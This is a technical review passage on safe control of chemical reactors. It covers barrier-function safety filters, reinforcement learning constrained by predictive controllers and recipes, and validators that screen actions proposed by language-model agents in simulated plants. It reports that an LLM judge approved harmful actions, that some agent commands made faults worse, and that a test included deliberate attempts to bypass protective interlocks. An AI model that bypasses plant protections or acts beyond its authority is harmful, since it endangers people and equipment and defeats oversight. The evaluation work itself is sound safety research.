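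Yang and colleagues prove, for a simple moving point, that sampling adds an error term to the barrier's guarantee and that this term vanishes as the time step shrinks. They consider steps of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough for robot simulations. A controller with longer steps can use a discrete version of the condition, which requires the predicted value of h at the next step to be at least ρ times its present value. For a = 1 per minute and six-second steps, ρ would be about 0.9. The prediction accounts for acceleration during the step, but the condition applies only at the control steps, so the engineer still needs a margin for what happens between them.

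Slow equipment is a bigger problem than slow sampling. If the controller sets a valve and the coolant temperature follows later, the command has no immediate effect on dT/dt, so the simple barrier condition does not restrict the command. Engineers can instead write a condition on higher derivatives, or simulate a backup controller with the delay included. In the quadrotor test, a filter using higher derivatives restricted the thrust but could not use the craft's rotation, which affects altitude less directly. The quadrotor stayed within the altitude limit, but its position error was 3.71 m, about six times the error with the filter based on a simulated backup.

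A predictive filter also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the solver may run out of time. As in the recursive feasibility argument, the controller can then carry out the rest of the last valid plan, which is still in memory, and switch to the terminal controller when that plan ends. This fallback protects against a failed calculation as long as the computer itself is still working.

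Another option is to do the difficult calculation in advance. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) presents a filter that needs no optimisation while the plant is running. But the method applies to linear systems, and a reactor is far from linear if its heat production roughly doubles with every ten-degree rise in temperature.

In Kaypak and colleagues' system, the planner starts again if every plan it samples fails the safety check. After five such failures, it drops the barrier condition and looks for the actions with the largest predicted safety margin. This is a sensible emergency response, but the guarantee no longer applies.

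Filters can also reduce production without failing. The closest permitted action is the smallest correction at that moment, but it may not keep the plant productive. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, describe how a controller that settles properly on its own can cycle endlessly or settle in the wrong place once a barrier filter corrects it. They reduce the problem by tuning the controller and the filter together. In their simulated obstacle-avoidance tasks, this could remove the unwanted resting points while the system stayed inside the safe set.

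The stirred tank has an obvious unwanted resting point. If the coolant stays at 280 K, the tank settles near 304 K, well within its temperature limit, but only about 2% of the feed reacts. The tank is then full of unreacted A, which makes the restart dangerous. A filter that uses h = 370 − T leaves the concentration of A out of the safety margin. With 0.9 mol/L of A in the tank, the version that includes concentration would keep the temperature at or below 343 K until more of the A had reacted.

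### Policies that come to lean on the filter

An engineer can add a filter after a policy is trained or keep it in place during training. Training with the filter usually gives better performance, because the policy learns what happens after its actions are corrected. On the quadrotor, both kinds of policy stayed within the limit in every run, but those given the filter only after training tracked the intended path 41 to 45% less accurately.

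The drawback is that the quadrotor policies trained with the filter broke the limit in every run when it was switched off. The task exaggerates this effect, because the path they had to follow was designed to cross the limit and the filter had always stopped them from following it all the way. But a plant can create the same incentive to cross the limit whenever the most profitable operating point is beyond it.

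Yang and colleagues measured this dependence in a simulation where a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter, plus a penalty when it intervenes | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

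When run without the filter, a policy trained with the filter but no penalty did worse than a policy trained with no protection at all. The filter had corrected the policy's mistakes before they had consequences, so training did not discourage them. The penalty discourages them by lowering the reward when the proposed action breaks the barrier condition or differs from the corrected action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) also penalises the difference between the proposed and corrected actions. Similarly, the retraining that Bo and colleagues used on the stirred tank made the policy safer when it ran without its supervisor.

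Yang and colleagues see the penalty as a way to do without a filter after training, and they ran a humanoid robot without one on stairs and around obstacles. A chemical plant should keep the filter, because a 92.7% success rate means about one failure in 14 runs. The penalty is still useful in a plant because, when the policy rarely needs correction, an increase in corrections probably means that the process or the policy has changed. If the filter fails, control should switch to a conventional loop or a safe shutdown, never to the unfiltered policy.

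Ju and colleagues' filter uses several neural networks, trained on simulated falls, to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright. Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. Shorter predictions missed failures that were still developing, and 50-step predictions made the filter too cautious. When the networks disagree, the filter can correct the action less. That may suit a robot that has to keep moving, but in a reactor, uncertainty is a reason for more caution.

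Few of these filters have been near a chemical process, even in simulation:

| Study | How it protects the system | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | Precomputed safe set, retraining and a table of safe actions | Simulated stirred-tank reactor |
| Tian and colleagues | Blend with a predictive controller | Simulated stirred-tank reactor, blood glucose, balancing tasks |
| Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) | Plan back to a safe region | Simulated pendulum |
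| Yang and colleagues | Barrier function during training | Simulated navigation, real humanoid robot |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | Barrier built from a simulated backup | Simulated ground vehicle and quadrotor |
| Kaypak and colleagues | Learned barrier inside a planner | Simulated vehicles |
| Ju and colleagues | Learned prediction of failure | Simulated four-legged robot |
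| Chen and colleagues | Barrier tuned together with the controller | Simulated obstacle avoidance |

The robot studies are reasonable evidence that the algorithms work and run fast enough, since most reactors change far more slowly than a quadrotor. They are much weaker evidence that the algorithms' assumptions hold in a reactor. A quadrotor's equations of motion are well known, and its position and speed can be measured many times a second. In a reactor, the filter may have to estimate the concentration, the jacket gets dirtier from month to month, and the list of possible reactions may be incomplete.

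## Controllers whose structure carries the constraint

A safety filter corrects whatever the policy proposes. Engineers can instead restrict what training may change by starting from a controller whose form they already trust, such as a predictive controller or an operating recipe, and letting reinforcement learning adjust only some of its parameters. The controller then behaves sensibly before any training, and engineers can still understand at least part of it afterwards. Whether its guarantees still hold depends on which parameters the algorithm may change and by how much.

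### A neural network that starts as a predictive controller

If a predictive controller's model and limits are linear and its objective is quadratic, a computer can solve its optimisation problem for all states in advance instead of at every step. This method, called explicit MPC, divides the states into regions and gives a linear formula for the action in each. A proportional loop on the stirred tank also has a linear formula in each of three regions. It sets the coolant to 320 K when the tank temperature T is below 340 K, to 300 − 2(T − 350) K between 340 and 360 K, and to 280 K above that.

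Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, built a network that reproduces such a solution exactly. Three layers find the region that contains the current state, and two more calculate the formula for that region. The region-finding layers use on-off functions, which ordinary training cannot adjust, so Braniff and Tian added a small trainable network for each region:

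action = linear formula for the region + trained correction

Each small network starts with weights in opposite pairs that cancel, so its correction is zero at first and the whole network acts exactly like the predictive controller. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), then trains the corrections, but without the random actions it normally uses to explore.

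The reactor test simulates the chemistry of the T2 Laboratories explosion in a continuous 4,000-litre tank. The safety limit is 480 K (207 °C), where Braniff and Tian expect the second, violent reaction to become significant. This limit is generous because the reaction began at about 472 K in the T2 investigation. A training run that exceeded 480 K ended at once and added a penalty of 100,000 to the cost function. Each controller had 50 training runs, with ten test runs before and after.

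| Controller | Violations during training | Average test cost before training | Average test cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DDPG, good random start | 1 | 800 | 664 |
| Standard DDPG, poor random start | 9 | over 30,000 | 604 |
| YANN with DDPG | 0 | 94 | 92 |

The YANN had nearly all of its advantage before training began. Training lowered its cost by 2% and made four of the ten test runs slightly worse. The study is therefore better evidence for linear predictive control than for learning on top of it. Fifty runs is also very little training for standard DDPG, since Bo and colleagues used 10,000 for a simpler reactor. Having no violations in 50 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate as high as about 6% per run.

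By construction, the untrained network gives the same action as the predictive controller, which provably respects its limits if the process follows the linear model. The real reactor doesn't follow that model, because with the study's constants the second reaction speeds up about eightfold between 475 and 480 K, which a linear model cannot represent. A pendulum test in the same paper shows how poorly a linear design can control a nonlinear system. From two of ten starting positions, training reduced the network's cost from about 1,350 to 127.

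Further training weakens the guarantee even for the linear model, because the design doesn't limit the size of the correction. Braniff and Tian rely on small training steps to keep the controller from getting worse, and they describe the result as "heuristic confidence", not a guarantee.

### Leaving room for the network's errors

A network can keep a predictive controller's guarantee if the controller was designed to tolerate the network's errors. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, do this in five steps:

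1. Choose ε, the largest error the network may make in the action.
2. Design a predictive controller with limits tightened enough to withstand that error at every step.
3. Estimate L₁, the most the controller's action changes per unit change in the state, and set a maximum L₂ for the network.
4. Calculate the controller's action at enough states that every possible state is within a distance δ of one of them.
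5. Train the network on these samples until its error at every sample is at most a smaller value, e. Then freeze it.

The required distance is δ = (ε − e)/(L₁ + L₂). Between samples, the difference between the two actions can grow by at most (L₁ + L₂)δ, so the total error stays within ε.

The example is a simulated reactor with four concentrations. With ε = 0.05, e = 0.01, L₁ = 3.15 and L₂ = 3.5, δ is 0.006, and covering the states took 6.4 million samples. The network broke no limit in 100 test runs, and it calculated each action in 0.6 milliseconds instead of 21. But the reactor runs at a constant temperature, so the test does not cover runaway. L₁ is also an estimate from 10,000 points, not a proven maximum, and the argument holds only if there is a nearby sample in the same region of the controller's solution. Each added state multiplies the number of samples, much as it multiplies the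 cells in a safe-set grid.

This guarantee covers model mismatch only up to the disturbance that the engineers allowed for, and it no longer holds if someone retrains the network without repeating the checks. But the tightened limits tolerate errors up to ε from any cause. Engineers could therefore add a YANN-style correction to such a controller and cut it off at ±ε. Neither study tries this, but the correction could keep learning without affecting the guarantee.

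### Reinforcement learning that fills in a recipe

Most batch plants follow a recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "raise the feed to this rate, hold this temperature, and wait until the tank contains this much". Experts choose the numbers, and simple control loops carry out the steps. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) keep the sequence and the loops but train a policy to choose the numbers.

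They simulated an industrial polymerisation reactor, which receives monomer and water during the batch and loses heat through a jacket and an external heat exchanger. The main temperature loop compares the reactor temperature with its setpoint and sends targets to two faster loops, one for the jacket and one for the exchanger. The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, including how fast to increase the feed, the temperature setpoint for each phase and the settings of the main temperature loop. The policy chooses the numbers for a phase one at a time, and then the simulation runs that phase. The policy makes 14 decisions per batch, compared with 600 for a controller that acts every 30 seconds for five hours.

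The process has limits on the total feed and on T_cf, the temperature the contents would reach after a cooling failure. The recipe does not enforce these limits. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, violations only reduce the reward.

The policies had mostly stopped improving by 40,000 training iterations. If each iteration is one choice of a number, 40,000 iterations is about 2,900 batches, or nearly ten years of production at 300 batches a year. The method needs less data than ordinary reinforcement learning, but it still needs a simulator.

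Brandner and Lucia also trained 288 ordinary policies that controlled the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 finished each of the 50 test batches within five hours, and only two of those 58 broke a limit in less than 5% of recorded states. The better of the two broke a limit in 1.54% of states and was slower than a fixed recipe with reasonable hand-chosen numbers. The three best recipe policies, each trained for a different objective, broke no limit in the 50 batches and finished more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe. This is strong evidence that the recipe makes the learning problem easier, because both methods had the same search over training settings.

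The result is weaker evidence of safety, because fifty batches without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of almost 6%, or 17 batches a year at a plant that runs 300. The study also ran its test batches on the simulator used in training, with new starting conditions, so it did not test the effect of differences between the simulator and a real plant.

The structure guarantees only that the plant always follows the same sequence and that each parameter stays within its permitted range, provided a separate program enforces that range. Both guarantees hold after any amount of retraining or drift in the process. Brandner and Lucia argue that the recipe should be safe within a range of parameters certified by experts, but the experts would have to certify combinations of parameters, not just each one separately, because a fast feed that is safe in a hot reactor may let monomer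 build up in a cool one. The temperature loops can correct moderate model errors but would not detect this build-up.

### Predictive controllers tuned by reinforcement learning

The most flexible of these designs keeps the predictive controller running and lets reinforcement learning tune its objective, its model or its safety condition. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys many such combinations. It notes that predictive control can guarantee its constraints only relative to a particular model, so it matters a great deal whether the tuning changes that model.

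Tuning the objective is attractive because a more accurate model doesn't always produce better control. In *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control*, Nejatbakhsh Esfahani and Mohammadpour Velni (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, the right change to the objective can fully compensate for an imperfect model. Nobody knows the right change in advance, so they use learning to search for it. The proof therefore guarantees nothing about the controller during the search.

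Tuning the model is riskier because reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the reward, which may not make its predictions more accurate. If the heat-transfer coefficient were tuned 10% too high, the controller would overestimate cooling, much as it does when the jacket is fouled. Its plan would still satisfy T ≤ 370 in the model, but the actual temperature could exceed the limit.

In *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control*, Brandner, Gros and Lucia (2025) tuned between 2 and 33 parameters of a predictive controller on a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The reactor had to stay between 80 and 140 °C, with a target of 126 °C, while two reaction parameters varied at random by up to 5%. For comparison, they trained a neural network with TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Rewards are negative, so a score closer to zero is better.

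| Controller | Score before training | Score after 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller, 2 tuned parameters | −91.5 | −66.7 |
| Neural network trained with TD3 | −506.4 | −167.9 |

The untuned predictive controller scored better than the fully trained network. However, the comparison of learning speeds is biased towards the predictive controller because its training used exact derivatives of the simulator, which are not available for a real plant.

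The limits on temperature and concentration were soft in this study. In Brandner and colleagues' example run, the untuned controller slightly exceeded a concentration limit, and tuning reduced the violation but did not eliminate it. The neural network stayed within the limit because its control moves were more conservative. A predictive structure therefore does not guarantee that the limits are met if the engineer lets the optimiser accept violations in exchange for speed.

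The same problem affects learned safety conditions. Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025), in *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, put the discrete barrier condition inside the predictive controller and add a slack σ:

h(next state) ≥ ρ h(present state) − σ

In two of the three versions, a neural network sets ρ, the fraction of the safety margin h that must remain after each step. Reinforcement learning trains this network along with part of the objective. When the controller cannot keep that much margin, the slack σ relaxes the requirement but incurs a large penalty.

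Dzhumageldyev and colleagues tested the method only on a simulated point that accelerates across a plane and must avoid obstacles, with its equations of motion known exactly. With one fixed obstacle, training reduced the cost from about 21,900 to 6,600. With two moving obstacles and a fixed one, the controller hit a moving obstacle before training and avoided it afterwards. A controller whose structure guaranteed safety would not have needed training to avoid it. The tested controller planned only six steps ahead, and such a planner can reach a state where no permitted action meets the condition. The researchers treat preventing this as outside the paper's scope.

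Newer work has not closed this gap. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) tests another learning predictive controller on a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The controller checks that the planned states stay within the limits, but it does not require the plan to end in a terminal region from which the process is known to stay safe. The test also assumes that the controller measures every state without noise.

### A hard guarantee that survives tuning

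Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, offer a much stronger guarantee by restricting each update. Their controller has a linear model and a set of possible errors around each prediction, and it plans so that every outcome in that set respects the limits. The learning works as follows:

1. Apply the controller's action and record where the process goes.
2. Let reinforcement learning look for parameters that improve performance.
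3. Accept only parameters for which every recorded transition would have fallen inside the predicted set.
4. Replan with the new parameters, and use the same limits when trying exploratory actions.

If the set covers everything the real process can do, the limits hold throughout learning. Zanon and Gros also show that no finite amount of data can prove the set is that complete unless engineers add assumptions about the process. A rare disturbance may be missing from the records, and fouling can push the process outside the set after years of good data.

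Strong nonlinearity makes the set very large. For the stirred tank at 0.5 mol/L, a linear model fitted at 350 K underestimates the reaction's heating by about 7 K/min at 355 K, 30 K/min at 360 K and 150 K/min at 370 K. Lowering the coolant from 300 to 280 K adds only 42 K/min of cooling. The controller could allow for the error at 355 K but not at 370 K, so it would have to keep the tank in a narrow band around 350 K.

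*Learning safety in model-based Reinforcement Learning using MPC and Gaussian Processes* (2022) points out that the linear model must also stay fixed during learning to keep the calculation manageable. The paper instead estimates the safe set from data, which allows more freedom but makes the controller safe only with a certain probability.

### What inspection is worth

In these simulations, structured controllers outperformed free-form policies with similar amounts of training. However, a predictive controller with an exact model of the process completed the polymerisation batches faster than any of the learned recipes. Guarantees also narrow the operating range. In Alsmeier and colleagues' reactor, the allowance for errors removes about a quarter of the permitted concentration range by the last steps of each plan.

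| Design | What training changes | What an engineer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Braniff and Tian | 3,416 weights | The original formula in each of 7 regions, but not the corrections |
| Brandner and Lucia | A network that chooses 14 recipe numbers | The numbers for each phase before it starts |
| Brandner and colleagues | 2 to 33 controller parameters | The model, objective, limits and current plan |

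Engineers can intervene most usefully at the recipe, because they can simulate a whole phase with a fouled jacket or a warmer feed before approving its numbers. A predictive controller's plan is just as readable, but it may change every few seconds, too fast for a person to review on a reactor like the stirred tank. For such a reactor, engineers would have to check the tuned parameters before installing them and block any update until they have repeated the checks.

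## Checking the actions that language-model agents propose

The controllers described so far set numerical values, such as a coolant temperature, a valve position or a recipe setting. When equipment fails, a plant often needs a different kind of action, such as starting a spare pump or cutting the feed. Operators usually choose these actions, but researchers are testing whether agents built on large language models could choose them instead.

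*From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes why operators might want help from a language model. A single fault can set off many alarms in quick succession. The operators then have to find the cause from noisy readings, work out which equipment it affects and carry out a recovery procedure. Some shifts have less experience than others. Conventional fault-handling software responds only to faults its designers listed, but a language model can read alarms, piping diagrams and written procedures and propose a response to an unlisted combination of faults.

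The same group's tutorial, *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), advises against letting a language model control valves directly, because the model may invent component names or ignore equipment limits. The agent instead works above the regulating loops, changing their setpoints or starting equipment. According to the tutorial, such an agent is the wrong tool if a table of rules already covers the faults, or if the process needs a response within milliseconds.

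A laboratory trial supports keeping the loops. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, let GPT-3.5 set the power of two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The average temperature error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. Decisions took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running in the meantime, so each decision relied on old readings. Delays that long would be dangerous on a reactor as fast as the stirred tank. The language models' physics calculations were also unreliable. Some ignored heat losses, and one set of predictions was 3.3 K too high after 30 seconds.

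### Executable, admissible and safe actions

An action is executable if the control system can carry it out, meaning that the command and the equipment exist and the value is within its permitted range. It is admissible if the agent is allowed to take it in the current situation, given the available evidence, the agent's authority and the plant's procedures. Whether it is safe depends on what the process does next.

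For example, when the stirred tank is at 360 K with 0.5 mol/L of A, setting the coolant to 300 K is executable because that temperature is within the permitted range. The action could also be admissible, if the agent is allowed to change the coolant, cites a genuine temperature reading and follows the procedure, but the tank would still overheat within seconds.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for checking the actions that agents propose, points out that an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend an action that lacks evidence or authority, or that would not work physically.

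A validator tests each proposed action before it reaches the plant. It rejects unsafe actions and usually returns the reason so that the agent can try again, whereas a predictive safety filter changes an unsafe action into a safe one. After a fixed number of rejections, a conventional fallback should take over.

Validators that apply rules are fast and, according to the tutorial, need almost no computation, but they cannot predict how the process will respond. They would accept a temperature setpoint that the plant cannot reach because its cooling valve is already fully open. A validator that simulates the action can detect this, but it takes longer and needs an accurate model.

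### OperAItor's simulated plant

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compared several validators on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen. The reactor normally runs at 336 K (63 °C) and 3.0 bar, and a distillation column separates the liquid that leaves it. The reaction absorbs heat, so the reactor cannot run away as the stirred tank can, but its pressure can still rise if the hydrogen does not escape fast enough. The reaction rates are invented, because industrial plants run this reaction in a much hotter gas.

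Eight regulating loops run the plant. It has 22 alarms, and five of its pumps have spares. Its 11 interlocks behave like trips, because each stays in effect until someone resets it. Four respond to temperature or pressure:

| Measured value | Threshold | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 348 K (75 °C) | Stop heating, start emergency cooling |
| Reactor pressure | 4.00 bar | Stop heating, open the hydrogen vent and blowdown valve |
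| Reactor pressure | 4.35 bar | The same, plus cut the feed to 40% and stop the plant |
| Column pressure | 1.35 bar | Stop feed and heating, open the cooling water fully, stop the plant |

The other seven respond to liquid levels, and four of those also stop the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the thresholds for the simulation, without a formal hazard study.

Every command passes through four stages:

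1. The regulating loops calculate their outputs from the measurements.
2. The agent's request may change a setpoint or the plant's feed rate, start a spare pump, or turn on auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling.
3. Any active interlock overrides the result.
4. The condition of the equipment determines what actually happens.

The agent cannot change a trip threshold or bypass an interlock. In Stage 4, however, equipment may not respond as an interlock commands. If a fault limits the hydrogen vent to 20% of its opening, an interlock's command to open it fully will not release any more gas. The Louisville reactor's vent similarly stayed shut.

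When monitoring software detects abnormal readings, the agent receives a ranked list of likely faults and information about the connected equipment, then proposes up to three commands. The top-ranked fault is often wrong. The simple diagnostic program ranked a real fault first in 14 of the 20 test scenarios, and GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did so in 15. Both included a real fault in their top three every time.

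### Five ways to check a proposal

All five configurations first check that the command is executable. Four also run a second test. If a proposal fails, the agent can try again, up to a total of four proposals.

| Configuration | Further test | If no proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | None | Not applicable |
| Language-model judge | A second call to the same model approves the action | No new action |
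| Digital twin | The plant recovers in a 30-minute simulation | The best proposal, if it beats doing nothing |
| Rule checks | The evidence, hazard, authority and procedure are in order | No new action |
| Rule checks plus projection | The same rules, then a 30-minute simulation | No new action |

The rule checks require the agent to submit a record with each proposal. The record must cite evidence from a trusted log of measurements, alarms and equipment states. A language model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. The record must also name the hazard and show that the required steps are complete. For a setpoint change, these steps include verifying the measurement and confirming that the loop is in automatic mode.

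The projection measures how close each quantity comes to its protective limit. For an upper limit, the margin is:

m = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

Each quantity's margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at its limit. The check rejects a plan if any quantity would cross its limit within 30 minutes, or if the smallest margin would be more than 0.2 lower than with no action. For the reactor temperature, a difference of 0.2 corresponds to about 2.5 K, so when temperature has the smallest margin, a plan can pass even if it makes the reactor 2 K hotter than doing nothing would.

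The check also rejects a plan that delays a trip if the trip would still happen within the 30 minutes, but the digital twin can send such a plan to the plant to gain time if it finds nothing better.

### Plant stops in 20 fault scenarios

Ten of the 20 scenarios have a single fault, and the other ten combine faults. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 runs ended in a plant stop. In scenarios where the plant would trip without help, the faults last until at least ten minutes after the trip would have happened, so an agent cannot succeed by waiting.

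Vyas and Mercangöz tested GPT-5 nano in two setups. In the first, it could make a new decision every five minutes as long as the monitoring software detected a fault. In the second, it made one decision per fault and another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. They tested three open-weight models only in the second setup.

| Plant stops out of 20 | No validation | Judge | Digital twin | Rule checks | Rules plus projection |
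|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, one decision per event | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every configuration did better than no agent. Much of the benefit came from starting a spare pump, which is an easy action. In 12 of the 20 scenarios, a pump failed while its spare still worked, and starting the spare solved all or part of the problem. A short program could do the same, but the study did not test one.

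The judge gave little protection. When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions, the judge approved some actions that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. The judge and the agent were the same model, so they could easily make the same mistakes.

The rule checks appear to have helped Llama 3.2 3B mainly by getting it to act. In the four scenarios where only a pump failed, the model did nothing without validation but started the spare within 2.5 minutes when the rule checks were in place. Filling in the record and receiving reasons for rejections may have guided it to the right command. The drop from 13 stops to 7 therefore doesn't show that the rules blocked dangerous proposals.

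In a separate test, the rules blocked 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals. Four of these were attempts to bypass a protective function, and six requested blowdown or emergency cooling without the required evidence.

Each combination of model, validator and scenario ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance. Even the drop from nine stops to five is weak evidence. If four runs stopped only without the validator and none stopped only with it, chance alone would still produce four changes in the same direction one time in eight. All four models are also small, and stronger ones might propose better actions.

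The simulation paused the plant during each decision, which gave slow validators an unrealistic advantage. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds for GPT-5 nano without validation to 405 seconds (almost 7 minutes) for Mistral with the digital twin. When the pump that returns liquid to the top of the column failed, the plant stopped 6.9 minutes later. Detecting that fault took 2 minutes in a separate test. If detection took as long here, about 5 minutes would have remained, and an average Mistral decision with the digital twin would have come too late.

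A plant stop interrupts production, and the study assumes a charge of $20,000 for each one, but a stop usually means that an interlock worked as intended. The results therefore measure how well agents keep the plant running and how often they avoid triggering the protective system, not how often an accident such as a burst vessel would occur.

### Actions that made the fault worse

In one scenario, the drum that collects condensed liquid from the top of the column began to leak ten minutes into the run. Without an agent, the liquid level fell too low and the plant stopped at 46 minutes. When GPT-5 nano acted without validation, its command was executable and concerned the right vessel, but it lowered the drum's level setpoint. The control loop then drew out even more liquid, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes.

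With the digital twin, the agent reduced the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. That reduced the flow from the drum back to the column and kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

In another scenario, the hydrogen vent gradually became restricted. Both the agents without validation and those with the judge repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. These actions dealt with the reactor pressure but upset the column. The drum level fell too low at about 240 minutes, after the vent had recovered, which an agent monitoring only the reactor would have missed.

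More information didn't reliably prevent such mistakes. In extra trials on six failed scenarios, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini sometimes kept proposing to send more liquid from the drum to the column while the drum was emptying, even though they had the level readings and a description of the loops.

### Four faults that no single action could fix

Four scenarios include a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns vapour from the top of the column into liquid. The fault reduces the condenser's effectiveness to a fifth of its normal level. The cooling-water valve is normally about 60% open, so opening it fully increases the flow by two-thirds at most. The condenser would then provide only about a third of its normal cooling if temperatures stayed the same. Vapour builds up and raises the pressure, and the drum receives too little liquid. The plant stopped after 13 minutes when this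 was the only fault.

Vyas and Mercangöz searched for a single action that would keep the simulated plant within its limits. They tried starting spare pumps, changing the feed rate, opening the blowdown valve, starting emergency cooling and changing the column's temperature setpoints. None worked in any of the four scenarios. They did not test combinations of actions. A combination might work, because cutting the steam and the feed together would reduce the vapour faster than cutting either alone.

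If nothing works, the right decision is to shut down in an orderly way or hand over to an operator. The search program handed over. The agents in the main trials had no shutdown command, and the scoring counted every stop as a failure. These four scenarios and three in which the drum leaked account for most of the stops, which probably explains why so many configurations ended with exactly seven stops.

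### A pressure sensor that reads low

Five scenarios include a reactor pressure sensor that reads 1.2 bar too low. At a true pressure of 3.0 bar it shows 1.8. The pressure loop then closes the hydrogen vent to bring the reading back up to 3.0, which would put the true pressure at 4.2 bar, above the 4.00 bar trip.

An agent can choose a pressure setpoint from 2.5 to 3.4 bar, and commands for both 2.5 and 3.4 bar are executable. This sensor reads 1.2 bar low, so a setpoint of 2.5 bar corresponds to a true pressure of 3.7 bar, which is below the trip. If the agent trusted the low reading and raised the setpoint to 3.4 bar, the true target would be 4.6 bar, above both pressure trips.

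The interlocks in the simulation use the true pressure, so they still work when the control system's sensor is wrong. If they shared that sensor, the reactor could settle at 4.2 bar while every screen showed 3.0. When the sensor's bias was the only fault and no agent acted, the plant stopped more than three hours later because the liquid level at the bottom of the column was too high. The pressure trip turns off the reactor's heating, so the excess liquid was probably unreacted isopropanol.

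The digital twin also starts from the true state of the plant. A twin of a real plant would have to estimate that state from measurements. If it used the biased reading, it would start 1.2 bar too low and could approve an action that takes the reactor past its trip pressure. Vyas and Mercangöz did not test an inaccurate twin, so the simulation-based results show what a perfect model can achieve.

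### The Tennessee Eastman process

Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested agents on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated plant that can become unstable. An exothermic reactor feeds a condenser, a separator and a product stripper, and a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kPa (30 bar) above atmospheric pressure or 175 °C, or if the liquid in one of three vessels gets too high or too low.

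The agent acts when a new alarm sounds and at least every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. It can change nine setpoints, switch on conventional control functions that engineers have already designed, start one of four tested procedures, do nothing or order a shutdown. Each action takes effect after three minutes, so conditions in the plant keep changing while the agent decides.

For setpoint changes and control functions, the validator simulates the next six hours twice, once with the proposed action a and once with no action, written 0. Let τ be the time until a trip, which is infinite if none occurs within six hours. Let M_P and M_T be the smallest distances below the pressure and temperature limits. The validator rejects the action if any of these holds:

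- τ(a) is finite and τ(0) is infinite
- τ(a) < τ(0) − 0.1 hours
- M_P(a) < 25 kPa and M_P(a) ≤ M_P(0) − 1 kPa
- M_T(a) < 3 °C and M_T(a) ≤ M_T(0) − 1 °C

Suppose the pressure would peak at 2,960 kPa with no action. An action that raises the peak to 2,980 kPa fails, because it leaves a margin of only 20 kPa below the limit. An action that raises it to 2,970 kPa passes, although it also brings the pressure closer to the limit. If the plant would trip with no action, an action can pass even if it makes the trip happen up to six minutes sooner. Liquid levels have no minimum margin, so an action can bring a vessel close to its level trip and still pass.

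Alhazmi tested each controller in 39 runs, covering 13 scenarios with three patterns of measurement noise each. In 15 of those runs, the right decision was to do nothing. One comparison used the basic loops alone. Another, "full conventional control", added functions that correct the feed composition and cut production as the pressure approaches its limit. A scripted supervisor followed nine alarm-response rules and had the same information, actions and validator as the language models.

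| Controller | Runs without a trip (of 39) | Needless interventions (in 15 runs) | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 24 | 0 | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 9 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 7 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 1,058 |

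The language models prevented almost every trip that occurred with the basic loops alone, but so did nine simple rules. Full conventional control prevented all of them, never intervened needlessly and produced more. The models could switch on the same conventional functions, and often recovered the plant by doing so. In a further test without language models, switching on the production-cutting functions at the first opportunity prevented a trip in every scenario across five types of disturbance.

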